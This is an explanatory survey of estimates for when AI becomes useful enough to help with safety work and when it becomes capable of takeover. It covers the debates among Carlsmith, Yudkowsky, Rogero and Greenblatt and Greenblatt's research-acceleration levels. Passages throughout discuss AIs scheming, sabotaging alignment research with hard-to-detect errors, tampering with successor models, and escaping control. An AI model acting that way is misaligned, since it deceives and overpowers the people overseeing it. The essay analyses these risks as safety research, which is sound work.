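# Estimates of the capability levels at which AI becomes transformatively useful and capable of catastrophe

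## The two thresholds and the scales used to place them

Companies that build advanced AI, and many researchers worried about where it leads, expect AI to do much of the work of keeping later AI safe. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan…* (80,000 Hours, 2026) ascribes such a plan to every AI company. The work could include alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), fixing weaknesses in software, and watching other AI systems for signs of misbehaviour.

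A plan of this kind depends on AI that is good enough to help arriving before AI that could take control without anyone being able to stop it. If the order is reversed, any AI good enough to help could already take control, and people have to make it safe without its help. Anyone who relies on the plan needs a rough idea of how capable AI must be to reach each threshold and how far apart the two thresholds are.

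The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes the problem as two simultaneous feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can safely work with to improve safety research, risk forecasting and their ability to restrain development, which lets them work safely with the next, stronger system. The plan succeeds if the safety loop keeps pace with the capability loop or restrains it.

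### Usefulness, danger and the window

The *usefulness threshold* is the lowest capability level at which AI labour could greatly improve society's ability to handle later, more capable AI. AI above this threshold is *transformatively useful*, meaning that it could substantially reduce the risk from later systems if fully deployed. Using a single threshold is a slight simplification. Carlsmith notes that AI might be able to help rival developers reach agreements at a lower capability level than alignment research requires.

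The *danger threshold* is the lowest capability level at which AI systems could cause a catastrophe or take control, given the countermeasures in place. *Countermeasures* are the security, monitoring and other defences that limit what an AI could do if it turned against people. "Danger" here means loss of control to AI, unless the source says otherwise. Misuse, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a pathogen, is a different problem and may arise at a different capability level.

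The *window* is the range of capability between the two thresholds, if there is one. Carlsmith calls it the "sweet spot".

A kiln works in a similar way. Suppose bricks harden at 900 degrees and the kiln's walls crack at 1,100. Between those temperatures, the potter can safely bake bricks and use them to build a thicker kiln that will hold a hotter fire. The walls represent the countermeasures. If thicker walls crack only at 1,200 degrees, the upper end of the window rises by 100 degrees. If the walls crack at 850, there is no window, and the potter has to get the bricks from somewhere else.

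Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI has no window between the two thresholds, or that developers will pass through it too fast to get much done. The window also matters for deciding when to slow down. If developers can pause only once, a pause inside the window is more useful than an earlier one, because AI can do useful work during it. Carlsmith is wary of relying too heavily on this argument, because early restraint may be good practice for later restraint, and people have reason to doubt anyone who races towards dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment.

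### The scales

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. Researchers have instead used several imperfect scales.

**Comparison with human experts.** This scale ranks an AI by which people it can match or beat. One important level is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024) defines it as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task a person could do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. A system that writes better software than any engineer but drafts worse contracts than a good lawyer falls short. Greenblatt limits the human experts to AI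 tools from January 2023. Otherwise, an expert could match the AI by passing it every question. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a higher level, at which AI is *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

**Research labour acceleration** is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work without AI to match the benefit AI gives their research. The figure is 2x if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having all its researchers think, write, code and hold meetings at double speed without them. Similar-sounding quantities can differ greatly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) points out that having four times as many staff is worth much less than having the same staff work four times as fast, and that AI doing 90% of the work can be worth much less than a tenfold acceleration.

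**Coding uplift** is a narrower quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *My picture of the present in AI* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimated it at about 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of April 2026, for engineering broadly defined to include design and meetings. If asked how much longer their current work would take without AI, engineers might have said 3 to 20 times, but that would overstate the gain because they had shifted towards the tasks where AI helps most.

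Counting code misleads in a similar way. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line of code is as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

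**Overall progress speed-up.** This is how many times faster AI capabilities improve, after allowing for limits such as computing power. It is usually much smaller than the acceleration of labour, and Redwood Research gives a simple model of why. Let $L$ be the labour acceleration and $C$ the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. Then

$$\text{speed of AI research} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}.$$

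If staff work four times as fast with the same computers, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But research of this kind supplies only about two-thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. The overall speed-up is therefore

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75.$$

On these assumptions, doubling the pace of progress requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3x. The exponents are guesses, however, and Redwood Research finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, the same fourfold acceleration gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3x and 2.1x respectively.

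Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3x to 3x, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the gain. Engineers already had some AI help in that earlier period, so the figure is not quite a comparison with a world without AI.

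An AI's **time horizon** is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is a measure of task difficulty, and the AI usually finishes sooner than a person would. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project.

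Horizons have since grown a great deal. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

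**Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).** The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into this single score, giving more weight to the more informative benchmarks. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, with a higher score for mathematics than for software. This gap is a small example of uneven abilities, which are a problem for every single-number scale.

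When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra, which scores 16 points above GPT-5, would have a horizon of about 21 hours, roughly half the reported work week. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but it gives reason for caution when converting one scale into another.

**What happens if humans are removed.** This scale measures how much output a field would lose if people stopped working in it and left everything to machines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, set out three points on it in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The lowest is *adequacy*, where machines alone can make some progress, however poor. Farming has not reached it, because tractors multiply a farm's output but produce nothing without people. *Parity* comes when losing the AI would slow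 the field more than losing the humans would. At *supremacy* the field does better without people, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the computer play worse.

A related idea is "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about this idea between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee.

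### Ability, deployment and countermeasures

A system's capability is separate from how widely people use it. A new model that could greatly speed up research may hardly do so for some months because staff have not yet learned to work with it. Greenblatt's definition of research labour acceleration therefore assumes a period of adjustment, such as six months, followed by broad use. Measured speed-ups reflect both capability and adoption. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic gained more from AI than OpenAI did, partly because Anthropic had better internal models and partly because it had adapted better to using them.

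The usefulness threshold concerns what an AI can do. A company could have AI well above the threshold and still use nearly all of its labour to develop products or build a stronger successor. Carlsmith lists underinvestment in safety work as one of the main practical worries about the whole strategy.

The level at which AI becomes capable of catastrophe depends on the countermeasures in place. Carlsmith's examples include hardening the world's software, monitoring for rogue AI, and developing cheap, rapid tests for engineered diseases. A model that could do great harm from inside a badly secured company might be unable to do so from inside a well-secured one. A claim that AI at a given level is dangerous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the defences assumed. AI labour can also help build those defences, so work done in the window between the two thresholds can widen it.

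Beyond the danger threshold, AI systems *could* take control, and people are relying on them to choose not to. Crossing the threshold therefore does not by itself cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this range the "spicy zone" and thinks developers might still work there, provided they have learned enough about shaping AI systems' motivations.

### Dates and what they leave out

Many published figures are dates. Even an accurate forecast of when AI will reach a given capability level does not directly show whether AI at that level could cause a catastrophe.

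Cotra's post, for example, contains both kinds of statement. Her forecasts of arrival were that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. She makes a claim about danger only for the far end, when AI has also reached supremacy in making chips, power plants and everything else it runs on. She says taking over the world would then be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. That is a level at which she thinks takeover would be *easy*. The danger threshold is the lowest level at which takeover is possible, which could be far lower.

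Her debate with Lee is also about whether and when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent and Lee thinks it may never come, but a reader could agree with either and also believe that AI could take control while it still needed human workers.

A model can also cross a capability threshold while the risk from it remains low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July 2026 were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Similarly, a high capability score doesn't guarantee that a model can do an employee's work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's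 own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

Dates matter once someone has placed both thresholds, because the pace of progress determines how long the window between them lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes transformatively useful at a time horizon of one work week (40 hours) and dangerous at one work year (2,000 hours). The second horizon is 50 times the first, which is between five and six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the window would last about 20 months. If AI then doubled the pace of its own improvement, the window would last about 10 months.

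## Theoretical arguments about whether useful AI can come before dangerous AI

Making superintelligent AI safe and taking over the world are both hard intellectual work. If they need much the same abilities, AI will become capable of both at about the same time, leaving little or no period when it can do useful safety work but can't yet take over. There will be such a period if a lot of safety work needs less ability than a takeover does. People were arguing about this well before AI was good enough to test the question.

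### Carlsmith's two conditions

Carlsmith defines both ends of the window more precisely. At the lower end, AI must be able to radically improve people's ability to build stronger AI safely, to judge how risky a given AI is, and to hold back when the risk is too high. At the upper end, it must have no plan for disempowering humanity that has a non-trivial chance of success.

Both ends of the window can vary by task. The window for diplomacy may open before the window for alignment research, and Carlsmith adds that the dangers may vary too. For instance, a model that rewrites a company's training code has chances to do harm that a model drafting a treaty does not. Better countermeasures raise the upper end, but Carlsmith doubts they can do so forever. He expects that restricting a superintelligence's options won't be enough, so developers who build one will have to enter the "spicy zone" and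 rely on its motives.

Besides a missing or very short window, he worries that AI could become dangerous at a *lower* capability level than the one at which it becomes useful. He also worries that developers may not notice they are in the window, or may stay inside it and still fail to get good safety work out of their AI, because they can't tell good work from bad or because the AI sabotages it.

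In a follow-up essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith expects any AI capable of seizing control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. One reason is that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, to make sure its successors shared its goals. He concludes that somebody will probably have AI capable of that research for at least some period before control is lost.

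This argument suggests that useful AI comes no later than a successful takeover, but it doesn't show that there is a gap between the two. A single training run could give a model both abilities at once. The word "eventually" also allows for an AI that takes over first and works on alignment afterwards.

### Yudkowsky's claim about weak acts

The best-known argument against a window in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from competition between developers. He says that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that a careful company doesn't solve the problem by building a weak, safe AI, because somebody else will soon build a strong, unsafe one.

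On this view, the careful company needs its AI to perform a *pivotal act*, a single very large action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks the example only mildly overstates the power required.

Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI could not do something that large, because if the act needed so little ability, people could do it now. They can't, because the developers they would have to stop are about as able as they are and don't want to be stopped. The act therefore takes an AI that can work out things its makers could not, and weakness no longer guarantees that such an AI is safe. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts". If he is right, the usefulness threshold is at or above the danger threshold.

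If a weak AI could do something, it doesn't follow that people could do it now, because AI could supply far more labour. For example, programmers know how to rewrite the world's most insecure software, but there are nowhere near enough of them to do it. A million copies of a competent AI programmer could, even if no copy were cleverer than a person. Yudkowsky could answer, probably correctly, that secure software wouldn't stop the next company from building something lethal. His argument then depends on whether a single act has to stop everybody from doing so.

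*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period through several contributions, none of which has to be decisive alone. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the opportunities a rogue AI would need to grow. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) likewise argues that many institutions could reach a safe outcome together without any one of them performing a pivotal act, although they would have to solve very difficult coordination problems. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

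Yudkowsky's claim is strong if survival requires one developer to overpower the rest, and much weaker if many smaller measures can together be enough. Which of these holds is partly an empirical question about politics. In 2019 Christiano gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this kind, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

*continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one assumption about how AI develops, a "Discrete World" in which weak systems can't kill anyone or help with alignment, while strong systems can do both. If abilities instead grow smoothly, there will be moderately strong systems in between, which is a real objection to dividing systems into only weak and strong. But smooth growth doesn't settle whether useful or dangerous AI comes first, because the systems in the middle might be moderately dangerous before they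 are moderately useful.

Smooth growth gives people chances to learn. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Yudkowsky worries that some problems appear only once an AI could defeat its makers, and experience with models that couldn't is limited evidence about those problems.

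### Rogero's argument from the abilities required

Joe Rogero made the case again on 6 October 2025 in a post, *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. The post is part of *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence that criticises plans in which AIs do most of the alignment work. Rogero argues from what alignment research demands of whoever does it, without relying on the idea of a pivotal act.

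Rogero argues against a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In it, AIs beat top human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that can be done on a computer, and they also weigh evidence better than groups of experts do. Rogero thinks these abilities, together with the speed of AI and the number of copies a company can run, could be enough to take over the world. He is about 60% confident of this.

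Rogero next argues that such an AI would understand its own goals. Human instructions always contain conflicts and gaps, and an AI that stopped to ask about every one would get nothing done. It must therefore be good at reconciling competing aims in its instructions, and could probably do the same with its own drives. Its job would also involve spending the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want and why, so it would discover any differences between its goals and those of humans. Rogero is more than 90% confident that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would be smart enough to wonder why it should solve it.

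Rogero adds a requirement, taken from a colleague, that the AI must be unable to design a successor that can defeat humanity, even if it can't do so itself. This is hard to satisfy for an AI that specialises in how AIs work. A vaccine researcher can be brilliant without knowing how to build a better vaccine researcher, but an alignment researcher works on the AI systems that will come next.

Rogero thinks that even if some level of ability met all these conditions, developers couldn't hit such a small target with current tools, and the leading companies would go straight past it. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a reason to expect this, arguing that nothing holds AI at the level of the best human scientists and that giving an AI ten times as much computing power can sometimes be done just by connecting ten times as many chips.

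The first step is persuasive about the AIs in the thought experiment, but Greenblatt had stipulated that they were extremely capable. Whether much weaker AI could make progress on alignment is a harder question. Rogero says it could not, but gives less support for this claim than for the others.

The danger threshold depends on what an AI could do, while the step about self-knowledge concerns only what it would want to do. An AI that knows its goals conflict with ours, but can't escape or cause a catastrophe, is still inside the window. A commenter on the post made a similar point, that people who plan to get work out of misaligned AIs don't usually imagine that the AIs are unaware of being misaligned, but hope to get useful work from them anyway. Self-knowledge makes that harder, since it gives the AI a reason to sabotage the work, but it doesn't remove the window.

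Whether self-knowledge leads to rebellion is an empirical question. Carlsmith discusses a similar view, "if science then scheming", that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would by default secretly work towards taking power. He points out that this view makes strong predictions about how much science people can get from AIs that don't scheme. Researchers can test those predictions as AI improves, though an AI that schemes well will try to pass the tests.

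The requirement about successors depends heavily on countermeasures. An AI that designed a stronger successor would still need a great many chips to train it, and a company can guard those chips. But guards can't easily stop an AI from slipping a subtle change into a model its makers have asked it to help train. Rogero raises this possibility in a later post, where he gives a 70% probability that any cognitive power sufficient to solve alignment is also sufficient to defeat humanity. That leaves a 30% chance that some level of cognitive power is enough for the first but not the second, so his confidence that the plan will fail rests partly on his expectation that companies would waste the opportunity.

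### Greenblatt's concession and replies

Greenblatt replied in the comments and conceded much of the argument. He thinks it is true almost by definition that misaligned AIs would be able to take over if people handed all safety work to them and deferred to their judgement. He and Rogero therefore agree that there is no window for *complete* automation of safety work.

But AI can reach the usefulness threshold without complete automation. Greenblatt thinks people can get a lot of helpful labour from weaker AIs while keeping them under control. That labour would mainly be used to align the more capable AIs that will later take over the work. It might also help to buy time, or to enhance human intelligence so that people can do more of the research themselves. Rogero replied that neither buying time nor enhancing human intelligence seems to require AI labour.

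Greenblatt also argues that AIs able to take over safety work need not be wildly superhuman and might be only just good enough. This could fail if one necessary ability lagged far behind the others. For example, an AI might run experiments better than any human but have poor judgement about which ones are worth running. If the only way to fix its judgement were to make the whole system vastly more capable, it would be far beyond people at everything else by the time it was ready for the job. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, especially if developers work directly on the weak spots. (He has set out numbered capability levels elsewhere, defined by how much AI accelerates research.) Whether he is right depends on how evenly AI's abilities develop, which can't be settled by reasoning about the word "alignment".

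Together these replies describe a plan that involves building AI past the danger threshold. Controlled AIs first help humans align a system about as capable as top experts. That system, which could take over but would not try to, then does the remaining work. The window only needs to be wide enough for the first step, but if that step goes wrong, people will then be relying on a misaligned AI that is able to take over.

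Greenblatt has put rough numbers on the later stage, in a hypothetical that he calls "really stupid" and that Rogero quotes to attack it. More than 100,000 AIs, each good enough for people to hand safety work to, would have to do the equivalent of 20 years of consecutive work before AI improved by another three standard deviations. If they succeeded, they would have an alignment method that kept working as AI improved, and if they failed, AI would take over. In this scenario, the company spends just 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of takeover.

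At face value, 100,000 workers over 20 years would provide two million years of labour. Rogero objects that a misaligned workforce with that much thinking power could defeat humanity however its labour was divided. He also thinks a company that puts 95% of its effort into capabilities will get capable AI long before it gets aligned AI. Greenblatt's scenario assumes that the workforce is already aligned, so the first objection matters only if that assumption fails. The second may apply even if the workforce is aligned, unless alignment research needs far less computing power than capabilities research.

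### What "solving alignment" means

Part of the disagreement is over what "alignment" means. Rogero uses it to mean roughly that a superintelligence would steer the future in a similar direction whether it followed the AI's *coherent extrapolated volition* or a human's. Coherent extrapolated volition is, loosely, what someone would want if they knew more and had thought it through. An AI could fail this very high standard even if it faithfully did its research, accepted correction and never tried to seize power.

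Greenblatt wants something more modest, an AI that robustly pursues its intended aims in practice when people defer to it on safety research and on managing the situation. It must not scheme, and it must really try to serve people's interests on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. It also has to stay that way as it comes to understand itself and its options better. Greenblatt agrees that this last requirement is probably hard to meet, but thinks AI might turn out this way with effort, or even by default.

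Both claims could therefore be true. Perhaps no AI too weak to take over could work out how to give a superintelligence human values, but such an AI could still help people build a trustworthy research assistant slightly better than the best humans. Carlsmith favours the same intermediate target, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as one. Rogero disputes Carlsmith's further claim that building one is much easier.

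Rogero thinks that thoroughly aligning even a weak AI would take such deep understanding that most of it would carry over to superintelligence, so he sees no easy halfway point. He guesses that people will have done about 0.1% of the work needed to align a superintelligence by the time AI is good enough to take over safety work. Greenblatt asked why he assumed the AIs doing that work would be misaligned. Rogero replied that if people could already build powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need its help to solve alignment. This reply works only if aligning the AI helpers is about as hard as aligning the superintelligence, which is the point in dispute.

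Changing the definition does not remove the whole disagreement. Rogero also believes that partial alignment makes more capable AI almost no safer until people have very nearly solved the problem, because any remaining difference in goals, however small, gives a smart AI a reason to take power. The computer scientist Boaz Barak reports in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, such as how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is some evidence that partial progress is possible, but it can't show that the progress would survive in an AI that had a real chance to take over, which is the case Rogero has in mind.

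Yudkowsky's standard is lower than either of theirs. In *AGI Ruin* he would settle for a powerful AI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He therefore isn't demanding perfect values, and he attributes the difficulty to the size of the task.

### Whether safety work divides into small tasks

In several of these arguments, one mind, or one team of similar minds, solves alignment from start to finish. Christiano instead expects early powerful AIs to learn small tasks with quick feedback, and large projects to combine those abilities, with many humans involved at first and fewer over time. An AI can suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose repairs without being able to carry out the whole project.

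If safety work divides in this way, Yudkowsky's case against weak AI is much weaker, because no AI has to generalize in one large step from its training to a pivotal act. Rogero's first step is also weaker, since no single worker needs the full set of abilities, and so is the argument from self-knowledge. Carlsmith notes that an AI doing limited, short-term tasks may not need long-term goals of its own, even if it contributes to a field with a long-term goal. An AI could still tamper with its successor, because one small task may be enough. Companies would also be just as likely to rush.

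Christiano predicted in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it would also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI may have roughly doubled the pace of AI research. If alignment research has not sped up to match, that would count against Christiano's prediction, though it could also mean that companies had not put enough AI labour into alignment.

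It is uncertain how far alignment work can be divided among many workers. A commenter under Rogero's post compared alignment to an excavation. If the ground is sand all the way down, more shovels always help, but if there is bedrock after the first few feet, the project has to wait for a breakthrough that no number of ordinary workers can supply. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak is closer to the sand view, since he doubts that a single brilliant idea will solve AI safety.

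Carlsmith's distinction between kinds of alignment research is more useful than a single answer for all of it. Much of the research is *empirical*. For example, researchers train a model to deceive and test whether a new method catches it. AI can run many separate experiments of this kind, and the results help people judge the work. Other research is *conceptual*, such as deciding whether a whole safety strategy rests on a mistake, and people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith hopes that empirical work will be enough, or nearly enough, to produce a trustworthy automated researcher, which could then help with conceptual work. If building that researcher requires major conceptual advances, weak AI will help much less.

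Splitting a hard problem into parts doesn't always make it easy to check. Carlsmith imagines a large crowd of average online workers trying to evaluate a new piece of string theory by dividing it into small questions. They would probably fail. Someone still has to see how the pieces fit together, and if only an AI can do that, that AI needs the strong abilities Rogero worried about.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how well people can check an AI's work. Yudkowsky thinks that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI is too weak to save the world. Christiano says that in virtually every field it is much easier to verify a solution than to produce one. That is often true, but there are exceptions. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error, which was unintentional.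 An AI that wanted its research to fail could deliberately choose errors that are similarly hard to find. Christiano's claim is therefore safest for work with a clear test at the end, and weakest for conceptual work by an AI that people don't trust.

AIs that divide up work can also be dangerous together even if none is dangerous alone. Ten thousand AIs that each check one part of a safety proposal may pose little threat if they can't communicate and people control what they produce. If they can coordinate, the threat depends on what all ten thousand could do together. Carlsmith allows for this when he says that humanity becomes more vulnerable as takeover requires fewer AIs and less coordination between them. The capability level at which AIs become dangerous therefore depends partly on how a company organises them.

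Even a problem that can be divided into parts takes time to solve. In the piece where he doubts that there is one magic insight, Barak also predicts no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and the large-scale deployment of powerful AI agents. If he is right, companies will be deploying capable agents throughout the economy while the first automated safety researchers are still getting started.

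## Individual judgement: capability levels defined by how much AI speeds up research

Greenblatt's reply to Rogero depends on AI being very helpful some way below the level at which it could take over safety work entirely. He already had a scale that ranks AIs by how much they speed up the staff of an AI company. Between 2024 and 2026, he attached guesses about skill, pace and risk to several points on it, though he calls many of these guesses very uncertain. Because he puts usefulness and danger on the same scale, readers can compare how far apart they are.

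### Transformatively useful AI and TED-AI

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* defines transformatively useful AI as AI capable of substantially reducing the risk from later AI systems. This is the level at which AI first becomes decisively useful, though people may still be doing much of the thinking. It complements TED-AI, the level at which human cognitive labour is obsolete.

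Neither Greenblatt nor Redwood Research equates TED-AI with the danger threshold, so the pair can't be assumed to mark the two ends of the window. Rogero comes closest, since he thinks AIs of roughly this kind could probably take over the world, but even that would only put TED-AI somewhere above the threshold, which might be much lower. Greenblatt treats TED-AI as a level at which danger is hard to exclude. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) gives a chance of about 25% that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete will be scheming, which is a guess about their motives rather than their abilities.

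Under Greenblatt's definition, TED-AI can cost up to five times as much as the experts. He first required it to cost half as much as they do, but dropped this because, once AIs outperform experts, wages should fall and computing prices should rise until employers hardly care which they hire. An AI could then fail the test because it is so capable. As another fix, he suggests comparing costs at the prices that would have held if AI had not automated any labour.

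### Greenblatt's four levels

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, from late 2024, defines a "3x AI" as one that gives a company a research labour acceleration of 3x if the company can spend as much on running the AI as it pays in salaries. Greenblatt measures labour because he wants the level to describe the AI. Two companies with the same model but different numbers of chips would progress at different speeds, and he would still call the model a 3x AI at both.

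His guesses for the four levels are below. The task lengths are time horizons, and he put three question marks after each of the first two.

| Level | What the AI is like | Task length | Overall progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | About as smart as a weak junior engineer (the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires), but very knowledgeable, fast and persistent; sometimes does really stupid things | 4 hours | About 1.6x |
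| 10x AI | About as smart as a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, with the same advantages; still somewhat less robust than a person | 2 days | About 3.2x |
| TED-AI | About as smart as a top human expert, and ahead in virtually every field because of its other advantages | Over 1 year | Very unclear, perhaps 15x |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Much more capable than people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and faster | No guess | No guess |

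A 3x AI works partly in close collaboration with people, like a more independent code editor, and partly alone on longer tasks, asking for help when needed. With TED-AI, human help no longer matters. Greenblatt guessed that the labour acceleration would then be above 30x, but the figure would depend heavily on the AI's cost and speed and on how well research divides among many workers. He expected 3x AIs to arrive more than a year before very generally superhuman ones.

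None of the four levels is labelled "transformatively useful", so the usefulness threshold has to be inferred. If safety research sped up as much as AI research, a safety team would get three years of labour from one year with a 3x AI, and ten years of labour with a 10x AI. A 10x speedup looks transformative, and a 3x speedup might be. However, Greenblatt expects his numbers to carry over to other digital research only if it is as measurable as AI research and developers have trained their AIs just as hard for it. Much safety research meets neither condition.

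### From faster labour to faster progress

The overall speed-ups come from a short calculation. Greenblatt assumed that two-fifths of AI progress came from better software, which faster researchers can speed up, and that the other three-fifths would continue at its old pace. He then deducted a share of the gain, the *bottleneck*, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. With $L$ for the labour acceleration and $b$ for the bottleneck,

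$$\text{overall speed-up} = \tfrac{2}{5}\big((L-1)(1-b)+1\big)+\tfrac{3}{5}.$$

For a 3x AI, the gain $L-1$ is 2. With no bottleneck, software progress triples and the total is $\tfrac{2}{5}\times 3+\tfrac{3}{5}=1.8$. If the bottleneck removes a quarter of the gain, software progress goes 2.5 times as fast and the total is 1.6. If it removes half, the total is 1.4. Greenblatt thought a quarter was about right.

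For a 10x AI, the same three bottlenecks give 4.6, 3.7 and 2.8. His own guess of 3.2 implies a bottleneck of about 39%. He compares the bottleneck to tax brackets, because the first doubling of labour loses little to the shortage of computing power and each later doubling loses more.

He also called the square root of the labour acceleration a reasonable starting point. Under that rule, a 3x AI speeds up overall progress by about 1.3x and a 10x AI by 1.9x. The two methods nearly agree at the first level and differ a lot at the second, so the figure of 3.2 deserves little weight.

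Redwood Research's formula from April 2026, which uses an exponent of 0.55 on labour, gives an overall speedup of about 1.55x for a 3x AI and 2.7x for a 10x AI. In this formula, software accounts for two-thirds of progress instead of two-fifths, which raises the speedup, but the bottleneck is harsher, which lowers it. These changes almost cancel out for a 3x AI, but the harsher bottleneck has the larger effect for a 10x AI.

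These conversions matter for the window because safety researchers need a lot of labour between one capability level and the next. With a 10x AI and progress at 2.7 times the old pace, they would get about 3.7 times as much labour per step of AI progress as they would without AI. With a 3x AI, they would get about 1.9 times as much. The benefit exists only because limited computing power slows capabilities research more than safety research. If safety experiments need as many chips as capabilities experiments, most of the benefit disappears.

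### Problems with the definition

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that companies now use AIs as part of training, to generate data and grade the model's answers. Without those AIs, the methods behind reasoning models might not work at all, and employees thinking at double speed might not make up for the loss. A fairly ordinary model such as GPT-4.1 might then already count as more than a 2x AI, which is clearly not what Greenblatt meant.

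Greenblatt replied that he meant only the work employees do or would typically do. The commenter pointed out the opposite problem with this definition: an AI could be mediocre at ordinary research tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that it set off very rapid progress, and it would still score below 2x. The commenter thought this unlikely in the near term. The exchange ended with a proposal that an AI reaches the level if it either doubles ordinary labour or makes overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast. This covers both cases but makes the definition depend on chips again, which Greenblatt had tried to avoid.

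He later regretted leaving out a level for AI that can fully automate AI research, which the scenario *AI 2027* calls the superhuman AI researcher. He thinks this level probably comes below TED-AI. To dominate experts at everything, an AI must fix every weakness it has compared with people, including poor vision, but most AI research doesn't require good vision. The fastest progress could therefore begin while AI still has obvious gaps, so TED-AI could be too late a point to start worrying.

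### Danger on the same scale

In April 2025 Greenblatt added estimates of risk. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why this risk grows with capability. AIs that can reason in ways people can't read are more likely to deceive their developers. Companies will use more capable AIs more heavily and let them do more without supervision. More capable AIs are also better at sabotage, at escaping control, and at the much harder task of defeating humanity after an escape.

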